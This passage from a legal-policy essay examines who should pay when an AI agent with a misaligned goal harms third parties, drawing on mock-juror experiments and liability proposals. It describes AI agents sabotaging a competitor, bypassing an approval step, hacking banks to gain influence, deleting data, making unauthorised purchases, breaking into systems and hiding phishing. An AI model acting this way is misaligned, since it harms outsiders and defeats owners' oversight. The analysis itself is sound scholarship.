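Late discovery of the goal helps some defences more than others. It does little for force majeure, because the goal was inside the owner's system even if nobody could find it. It can help considerably in negligence, because it explains why a careful owner's tests found nothing. A developer relying on the EU directive's state-of-knowledge defence would have a harder time, because the driver would reply that more ordinary tests could have found the defect.

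This escape from liability is also temporary. Once the developer knows what conditions produce the behaviour and warns its customers, the next distributor whose agent does the same thing can hardly call the behaviour undiscoverable.

In a negligence claim, the distributor doesn't have to prove a misaligned goal, because the rival must prove carelessness. If the distributor tested the agent, restricted its access and checked its log, it may be wiser to present that evidence and leave the agent's motives unexplained. An expensive inquiry into the agent's goal might find that the agent was trying to meet the 2% target.

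## Do ordinary jurors blame the AI instead of its owner?

In an American damages trial, a jury usually decides who was at fault and, in most states, what percentage of the fault each party bears. An owner who blames its AI's goals must therefore persuade ordinary people. Real verdicts don't record whether this argument works, because an AI does not appear on the verdict form, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In two sets of experiments from 2026, many people blamed the AI, but participants blamed the user almost as much when the AI chose its own goal as when it chose only its method.

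### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, recruited British and American participants online to read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. In the first study, 50 people rated how much Brown and the AI had each caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100, so both could score high. The AI averaged 80.4 and Brown 42.2. Participants also blamed the AI more, and thought the losses were less foreseeable for Brown (38.1) than for the AI (67.9).

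In the second study, each participant read one of three versions, with just over 50 people per version. In the first, Brown tells the AI to get the money by hacking the bank. In the second, he only asks for money, and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the third, he gives no instruction but mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence, so it robs the bank.

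| Who chose what | Brown as a cause | The AI as a cause | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the goal and the means | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 |
| Brown chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 |

Brown's rating as a cause fell by 31 points when the AI chose the means, but only by another 3 when it chose the goal too. The second drop was not statistically significant (p = .640), but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of 10 points, so the result doesn't prove that the AI's goal is irrelevant. Still, if jurors think like these participants, the parts distributor would get most of the available sympathy by showing that it never asked for the rival's orders to be cancelled. Expensive expert evidence that the purchasing agent had a goal of its own might add very little.

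Brown also scored 48 in a story where he gave no order and broke no rule. A business that had left a login in a shared folder would probably score higher.

### Swapping the roles and adding a developer

In a third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI tells Brown to "generate money quickly" and he decides to hack the bank. Participants rated him 92.7 as a cause, compared with 79.5 for the AI when it made the same decision. The AI scored 27.4 for giving the vague instruction, compared with 50.9 for Brown when he gave it.

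This pattern partly matches Hart and Honoré's view that a free human act can break the chain of causation. Participants held the human hacker almost entirely responsible, but when the AI did the hacking, they still attributed much of the outcome to the person behind it. A lawyer would also want to know how people judge a manager whose human employee responds to a vague instruction by robbing a bank. Carro and Lagnado did not test that case, so the AI's low score as instructor may only show that people are reluctant to treat an AI as the instigator.

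The fourth study added the system's developer. In the version where the AI chose the means, the developer had failed to run adequate safety tests, and Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. As causes, participants rated the developer 81.8, the AI 73.3 and Brown 38.1. Brown's score was nearly 13 points lower than in the second study, although the story now included a lapse of his own. The AI's score did not change significantly.

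This suggests that an owner would do better to blame the developer's testing than the AI's goals. But the two studies had different participants, and those in the fourth study were about eight years older on average, so the comparison is weaker than if people had been randomly assigned to the two groups. Jurors may also expect more from a company that decides which accounts its agent can open than from Brown, a private individual using a popular product.

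Another study suggests that how a lawyer describes the system could also matter. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, Brown's score fell to 25, even though his conduct was the same. A defence lawyer could use this effect by explaining every component of the purchasing agent to the jury.

### Where the AI's share goes

These participants could assign any amount of blame to the AI, but a real jury has to divide fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the AI's share when jurors learn that they cannot assign fault to the AI.

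The researchers recruited 199 Americans online, taught them a simplified test for legal fault, and gave each of them two of four stories in which somebody loses $100,000. In the story closest to the purchasing agent case, a shopkeeper and a restaurant owner share a server. The restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it frees up space by deleting the shopkeeper's records without asking. The AI pursues an assigned goal by harmful means, and none of the four stories involves an AI with a goal of its own.

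Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the AI's user, the company that built and ran the AI (which Nguyen and colleagues call the deployer) and the AI itself. Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The AI received some fault in about 25% of all answers, and in 37% of answers about the deleted records. One participant gave the AI 65% because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35%, but added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. People who credited everyday AI systems with planning or feelings gave the AI at most slightly more fault than others did.

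Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three participants had given identical first answers about a leaked manuscript, but they redistributed the AI's 15% very differently. The last column shows what the victim could recover if both defendants paid and the court deducted the victim's own share:

| | Victim | User | AI company | AI | Victim recovers |
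|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% | |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 35% | 55% | none | $90,000 |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 41% | 47% | none | $88,000 |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 45% | 30% | none | $75,000 |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B increased everyone else's share proportionally. Participant C lowered the company's share and raised the victim's and user's shares by more than the AI's original share.

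Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of blame to the victim or the user "leakage". How much they find depends on how much of the AI's share the company is expected to absorb. If it should absorb the whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to only the victim in 23 answers, only the user in 31 and both in 17. In the other 26, the company took roughly the whole share or more. If a proportional increase like participant B's doesn't count as leakage, the figure drops to 26 of 95 (27%).

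The lower figure is the better measure of whether jurors treated anyone unfairly, because American courts commonly divide an absent party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The higher figure measures how often somebody other than the company would be worse off. Both figures may include some jurors who would have changed their minds anyway, since no comparison group divided the fault twice without hearing that the AI was excluded.

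The user in these stories is the nearest equivalent to the distributor, and the user's share of the blame rose in 48 of the 97 answers. An owner that bought its agent from another company could therefore persuade jurors to blame the AI and still receive part of that blame. A company that both built and ran the AI, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in, has more to gain from blaming the AI.

How researchers ask the question also matters. After reports in 2026 of AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible. Of those polled, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the AI, and 7% chose the company whose systems were breached. The reported answers did not include the AI itself.

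### Joint and several liability

When two defendants are at fault, the victim's compensation may depend on whether both can pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from either one.

Suppose a jury finds the rival 10% at fault, the distributor 30% and the developer 60%, and the developer is bankrupt. Under several liability, the rival collects $120,000 of its $400,000 loss from the distributor. Under joint and several liability, it collects $360,000 from the distributor, which is unlikely to recover the developer's share.

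Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI and contributes to the same indivisible harm. They worry mainly that blame may shift from an AI company to a user with no money. They point out that Nevada generally uses several liability for negligence but makes an exception for toxic spills. The proposal would not affect a careful owner, but a slightly careless one could have to pay for a developer's much larger mistake. Although this is harsh, the victim chose neither the software nor the companies.

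Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the proposal. Joint and several liability helps a victim collect from the defendants, but it doesn't restore money the victim loses by being found partly at fault. In 23 of the 97 answers, the blame moved only to the victim.

Jurors who know the rule might also invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by explaining various liability rules to participants and showing them a live calculation of who would owe what. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed the legal result, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the level that made it liable for the whole award, and justified the change with an assumption that was not in the story.

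The result is reassuring but limited, because participants did not know which defendants could pay. They therefore had less reason to protect the victim against a defendant who couldn't. Real jurors can guess that a well-known AI developer has more money than a parts distributor.

### What an online story leaves out

The bank story states as fact that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts. In court, that would be the most disputed part of the case. The rival's lawyer would cross-examine the distributor's expert and repeatedly bring up the exposed login. The experiments show how people react once they accept the owner's account, but a real owner would first have to persuade jurors that it was true.

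The participants also differed from ordinary jurors. Everyone in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had at least a bachelor's degree. Some of Carro and Lagnado's participants were British, and English judges decide nearly all civil claims without a jury.

None of the participants discussed the case with other jurors. *Mock Jurors' Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims*, a systematic review, reports that researchers consider this lack of discussion one of the greatest threats to mock-juror research. But *Perceptions of Multiple Perpetrator Rape in the Courtroom* quotes an earlier researcher's view that individual responses "will generally predict jury outcomes". They may predict yes-or-no verdicts better than they predict percentages, which jurors can bargain over.

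Discussion among jurors could matter here. If each juror has a 25% chance of blaming the AI, a randomly chosen jury of 12 has a 97% chance of including at least one who does, but only about a 1% chance of having a majority who do. Most juries would hear the argument for blaming the AI, but the jurors defending it would usually be outnumbered.

The verdict form can also influence the result. In *Diverging Decisions?*, Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with an invented defamation case, and in the second the mock jurors deliberated in groups. In both, jurors who only chose a winner favoured the plaintiff more often than those who had to answer separate factual questions. An owner might therefore prefer a form that asks separately about carelessness, causation and foreseeability. The first form used by Nguyen and colleagues may have encouraged people to blame the AI, because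 it listed the AI as a possible wrongdoer, which a real form would not do.

### How a losing argument can still reduce an award

Jurors can reject a complete defence and still put most of the blame on someone other than the defendant, as a case against Tesla shows. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot ran a stop sign in Florida, killing a 22-year-old woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that Tesla argued the driver was entirely at fault. Exlitem reports that Tesla called the driver's negligence a superseding cause, and that the jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla.

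Tesla lost, but the split reduced its share of the $129 million in compensation to about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla.

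The driver could bear 67% of the blame because he was a person. The distributor's AI cannot bear any, so blaming it would reduce the award only if jurors shifted some of its blame to the rival or the developer. Suppose jurors think the rival was 10% at fault for storing its login badly, the distributor 70% and the AI 20%. If they add the AI's share to the distributor's, the rival recovers $360,000. If they instead give half of the AI's share to the rival, the rival recovers $320,000, and the distributor saves $40,000 even though its argument failed. In the few states that still apply contributory negligence, a rival found even 1% at fault would normally recover nothing.

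The argument might also make jurors less willing to call the owner careless. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. The results suggest people can see relying on AI as reasonable. But a doctor who follows a recommendation still makes the decision, whereas nobody at the distributor reviewed the cancellations.

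A ban on the argument would probably reduce these effects without eliminating them. The second stage of the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues resembled California's ban in § 1714.46, because participants learned that the AI could not be at fault. They still shifted blame to victims and users. Jurors in California can still hear what the agent did, but they may shift less blame than the participants did, because they will not first have been invited to assign the AI a percentage of the blame on a form. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a group that knew from the start that the AI could not be blamed.

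Jurors may need to be told that an AI cannot bear a share of the fault, and also who should bear it instead. American law already has a rule of this kind for employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19% at fault and his employer 45%. The court added the two shares, putting the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A legislature could direct courts to add an AI's share to its owner's in the same way. That would go well beyond California's ban, because even a careful owner could have to pay for its AI's conduct.

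## Should an owner ever be excused for goals it did not give the AI?

Excusing an owner for its AI's conduct is easiest to defend when the owner did everything a reasonable firm could do and the victim can still recover compensation from someone else. It is much harder to justify if the victim is left to bear the loss.

### Why a careful owner might deserve an excuse

Suppose the parts distributor had secured every login, tested its purchasing agent and required an employee to approve each cancellation. Suppose also that the agent's misaligned goal appeared in only 1 of every 5,000 test runs, and that the agent got around the approval step and cancelled the rival's orders. Making the distributor pay the $400,000 seems unfair, because it did not want the harm, could not have detected the goal and tried to prevent such acts. Its only other option was not to use the agent.

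Small firms also have little chance of finding such a goal. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) says that users typically lack both technical expertise and meaningful control over how a system behaves. One of Haykel's examples is OpenAI's Operator agent, which spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had built safeguards to prevent this. If those safeguards failed, nobody should expect a parts distributor to do better. But the reporter had given Operator access by logging it into his grocery account, much as the distributor supplied access in the original example.

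Heavy liability may also discourage businesses from using agents that do more good than harm. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* that who is held liable has shaped which technologies succeed in America. Herbosch, who studies AI liability through law and economics, points to "benefit externalization", meaning that some of an AI's benefits go to people other than the firm that pays for its accidents.

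Suppose the agent saves the distributor $1,500 a year, saves its customers $1,000 through faster deliveries, and causes other firms an expected loss of $2,000. The agent is worth using because its total benefit of $2,500 exceeds that loss. But if the distributor had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $500 a year by using the agent, so it would keep its clerk.

Haykel also discusses the theory that the law should place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For AI agents, this is often the developer, who controls the design, the training data and the safety protocols. That is a good reason to excuse the owner if the developer pays instead, but not if nobody pays.

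### Why the victim should not bear the loss

The distributor chose to use an unpredictable system and kept the savings, while the rival did neither. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, bases much of *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) on this difference. A customer harmed by an AI product can complain, demand compensation or switch to a competitor, which gives the seller some reason to be careful. Outsiders have no such influence, so without liability, firms will spend too little on protecting them.

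Blaming the AI does not help the rival either. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper argue that even if AI systems are more than "mere tools", liability must ultimately attach to a natural or legal person (abstract in *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

An excuse could also reward ignorance. If the distributor spends $3,000 on tests and discovers the agent's tendency, it can no longer claim that the sabotage was a surprise. If it runs no tests, it saves the money and might still be excused. A court can reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable owner would have discovered, rather than what this owner knew. However, judges decide what is reasonable partly by looking at what similar businesses do, and few businesses will test their agents if testing only creates evidence against them.

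The most serious objection to excusing owners is that they would be least liable for the systems they can control least. Suppose the distributor can choose between two agents that are equally likely to harm competitors. The first causes harm in ways its developer has documented, and the second for reasons nobody can predict. If the law excuses owners for unforeseeable goals, the distributor would face less liability by choosing the second agent.

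If courts applied the law on employees to AI, an owner could be excused for goals it did not give the AI. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, think that an owner would probably remain liable for an agent that used unwelcome means to reach the owner's goals. But if the agent pursued different goals, and this was more than an incidental deviation, that "would likely sever the principal's liability". They also warn that the risks from misalignment may grow as AI systems become more capable. If so, applying this law to AI could excuse owners from liability for a growing risk.

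### When reasonable care cannot remove the risk

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate for rogue agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Under negligence, the rival bears whatever risk remains after the distributor has taken reasonable care. Few people will object if that risk is tiny, but if it is large, negligence lets one business impose a substantial cost on another without paying for it.

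American law has a strict rule for activities such as blasting with dynamite, which stay dangerous no matter how careful people are. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes extending this rule to advanced AI. His main example is OpenAI's test of the models that broke into Hugging Face. He argues that the rule would spare judges and juries from interpreting cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

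Weil adds that courts tend to ask narrow questions in negligence cases. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to judge AI companies just as narrowly, without asking whether they should have built the system at all.

Strict liability would make firms consider whether to use an agent at all. A strictly liable distributor still won't buy a $5,000 safeguard against an expected loss of $2,000, but it will count the $2,000 as a cost of using the agent, and will keep its clerk if the agent saves it less than that. This is an advantage when the agent's benefits go mostly to its owner. When they go mostly to other people, strict liability discourages the use of useful agents, as Herbosch worries.

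Courts would struggle to extend the dynamite rule to a purchasing agent. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a highly significant risk of *physical* harm despite reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil and colleagues thought in 2024 that deploying agents was clearly uncommon, but that is much harder to argue for office agents now. The older Restatement (Second) also weighs an activity's value to the community, which would count against applying the rule to AI. Weil and colleagues concluded that most courts were unlikely to apply it to agents without "some major forcing event". The Hugging Face incident may prove to be that event for experimental hacking models, but it gives courts little reason to apply the rule to software that orders brake discs.

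Other scholars would keep negligence or limit the strict rule. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls strict liability for all AI harms a "siren song". Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence, with qualifications, for general-purpose models because it is the common law's most flexible claim. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault, provided, among other conditions, that the remaining risk is insurable. His rule for physical harm would cover the delivery driver hit by the forklift, but not the rival.

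Herbosch thinks that AI largely resembles traditional products, so tort law needs targeted changes rather than a new system. The main difficulties arise with very complex or opaque systems and with those that greatly benefit outsiders. He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from those who have no say, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved. Like the patient, the rival clearly had no say.

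One of his proposals would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which the developer would be strictly liable. If a misaligned goal came from the data, the distributor could then point to a developer who had to pay even without being careless. The proposal might not apply if the goal came from the scoring procedure instead.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability fails to deter harm too large for anyone to pay for. As Weil explains in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, once the damages would exceed a company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to care if the potential harm grows. He therefore proposes punitive damages (beyond the victim's loss) when an AI causes a modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe.

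Suppose a developer could pay at most $20 billion, and 1 in every 10,000 incidents of a certain kind would cause $120 billion of harm. Ordinary damages leave out the $100 billion that the developer could never pay. Adding about $10 million to the award in each smaller incident would make the developer take that $100 billion into account.

Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that state courts also have the power to award them for ordinary negligence or under strict liability. He accepts that people may reasonably question whether the calculation is practical, since a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. The extra damages also make sense only if precautions against the small harm would reduce the larger risk. The rival would probably receive no punitive damages,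 because cancelled orders for car parts were never close to becoming a catastrophe.

### Making the developer pay and excusing the innocent user

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, came closest to giving owners the excuse they want. Its sponsor, Victoria Gu, said it addressed cases where an AI does "something harmful that the user never intended" (Rhode Island Legislature, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025). The bill died in June 2025 (BillTrack50, *RI S0358*, 2025), but similar bills have followed.

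Weil illustrates the bill with a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest method is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it is doing, so a careful user would neither prevent nor notice it. The victims would have to prove two things to make the developer pay:

- The agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it.
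- Neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

Some torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. The Rhode Island Legislature's *H 8052* (2026) lets a court infer that state of mind in an AI if it would infer it from a human's conduct, unless the developer disproves it. The bill also bars a developer from arguing in its defense that AI systems cannot have mental states.

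This design could help the rival where negligence does not. Courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, but a human buyer who deliberately used a competitor's login to cancel its orders could be liable for intentional interference with the competitor's business.

It would also change who wants to prove the misaligned goal. Under H 8052, the developer escapes liability if the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. Deliberate sabotage would not meet that standard. According to BillTrack50's summary of a bill with the same design, a developer can also escape liability for a "capabilities failure", Weil and colleagues' term for a system that is not good enough at its job. The developer would therefore have reason to argue that the agent made a mistake, while the rival and the distributor argued that it acted deliberately.

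The design's weakness is that the victim must prove the user's innocence. The rival would have to argue that the distributor could not have foreseen the sabotage, although the distributor holds most of the evidence. If that fails, the rival has to argue the opposite in a negligence claim against the distributor. It could bring both claims together, but it might lose both if the records are poor. A legislature could avoid this by letting the victim recover from the developer first and leaving the developer and the user to argue about the user's conduct afterwards.

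Other proposals focus on developers' liability, whether or not the user is innocent. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Haykel explains that the proposed federal RISE Act of 2025 would instead protect developers from liability for their AI's errors when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use it, as long as the developers publish detailed information about their products. The professional would be responsible for the result. That may suit a lawyer who can check a draft, but it would be a poor model for an agent that acts without supervision.

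### Making whoever runs the agent pay

Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the customer using it might be jointly and severally liable. The rival would not need to prove what goal the agent was pursuing or who should have noticed. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would also make both the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

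Under joint liability, the distributor could still bear almost the whole loss if a clause in its contract limits what it can recover from the developer. A legislature that wants the developer to bear a substantial share would have to restrict such clauses.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A more modest reform would keep negligence but make the defendant prove that it was careful. Haykel suggests a version for developers, in which the court would presume the developer liable if a victim shows that the harm resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could then avoid liability by showing that it complied with the standards or, where none exist, that it put reasonable safeguards in place and maintained them.

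A legislature could apply the same idea to owners, as German law does for farmers with working animals. An owner would then have a strong reason to keep logs and test results, because missing records would count against it rather than the victim. This largely answers the objection that an excuse rewards ignorance, but it doesn't help a victim whose loss came from a goal that no reasonable owner or developer could have found.

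### Who would bear the $400,000?

The table shows how three of these rules would apply, with ordinary negligence for comparison. Its results are based on the assumptions that each rule covers financial loss, that the developer hosts the model, and that a court would find the sabotage foreseeable if the distributor had left the login exposed.

| Rule | Login exposed, no approval step | Distributor proves it was careful, and nobody could have found the goal | Records missing, so nobody can tell |
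|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Distributor | Rival | Rival |
| Developer strictly liable, innocent user excused | Distributor, in negligence | Developer | Possibly the rival |
| Host and user strictly liable | Distributor and developer | Distributor and developer | Distributor and developer |
| Negligence, with the owner proving its care | Distributor | Rival | Distributor |

A careless distributor pays at least part of the loss under every rule. The rules differ mainly when the distributor was careful or when nobody can tell whether it was.

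An excused distributor would still pay for the average risk through its subscription, but it would avoid a sudden bill of $400,000. If a developer with 1,000 customers has to pay for about five such incidents a year, it needs another $2,000 a year from each customer, which would raise a $500 monthly subscription to about $667. If a $500,000 change to the model prevented the incidents, the increase would be about $42 a month.

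### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance would ensure that a liable owner or developer could pay. Insurers can also charge less to firms that take precautions, which Weil and colleagues compare to discounts for safe drivers. But liability insurance pays only what the insured firm owes, so if the law excuses the distributor, its insurer owes the rival nothing. Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* that insurance without liability won't make companies pay for the harm they cause.

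Insurers would also have to price a risk they have little data on. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, describes them as entering "uncharted territory". Copies of the same model may fail together. If one faulty update led all 1,000 customers' agents to cancel a competitor's orders in the same week, the losses would reach $400 million, or 200 years of expected claims.

A no-fault fund would compensate the rival whether or not anybody was careless. Haykel cites the American vaccine injury programme, which is funded by the industry and has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. An AI fund would need to verify only that the harm happened and fell into a covered category, so nobody would have to prove what the agent's goal was.

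Haykel warns that developers may take less care if such a fund pays for their mistakes, and that the safest developers may leave if joining is voluntary. Suppose two developers of equal size each pay $2,000 per customer, although one causes expected losses of $500 per customer and the other $3,500. The safer one has good reason to quit, and if it does, the fund would have to charge the other $3,500 per customer. Compulsory membership and charges based on each developer's record would reduce both problems.

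The American oil spill fund is a better model for compensating harm caused by misaligned goals. It pays victims when the responsible party cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from that party. A similar AI fund could pay the rival promptly, then pursue the distributor or the developer. Because it would handle many such cases, it could afford the reruns and expert evidence that a single victim could not. Haykel suggests starting with narrow pilots, such as one for unauthorised transactions by financial agents.

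### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of this dispute is about facts. Who can prevent the harm most cheaply depends on the failure. The distributor could have moved the exposed login for almost nothing, but only the developer could have changed the model's training. Researchers could also measure how much risk remains after reasonable care and study whether stricter rules lead firms to abandon useful agents. Weil thinks fears about innovation are overstated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, firms will invest in it even if they have to pay for the harm it causes. That prediction could be right for a large developer and wrong for a small distributor.

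Opinions about punitive damages also depend partly on factual beliefs. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil reports that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that AI poses catastrophic risks or that the proposals are politically viable.

But suppose everybody agreed that the chance of sabotage was 1 in 200, that no affordable precaution would reduce it, that the agent's benefits exceeded its costs and that both firms had been careful. Somebody would still have to bear the $400,000 loss. If only wrongdoers should pay compensation, the rival should bear it. If people should pay for the risks they profit from, the distributor, the developer or both should. If compensating victims matters most, a fund might be better. The second view seems the fairest for commercial agents, because the two firms chose the risk and can include its cost in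 their prices, while the rival had no chance to refuse it.
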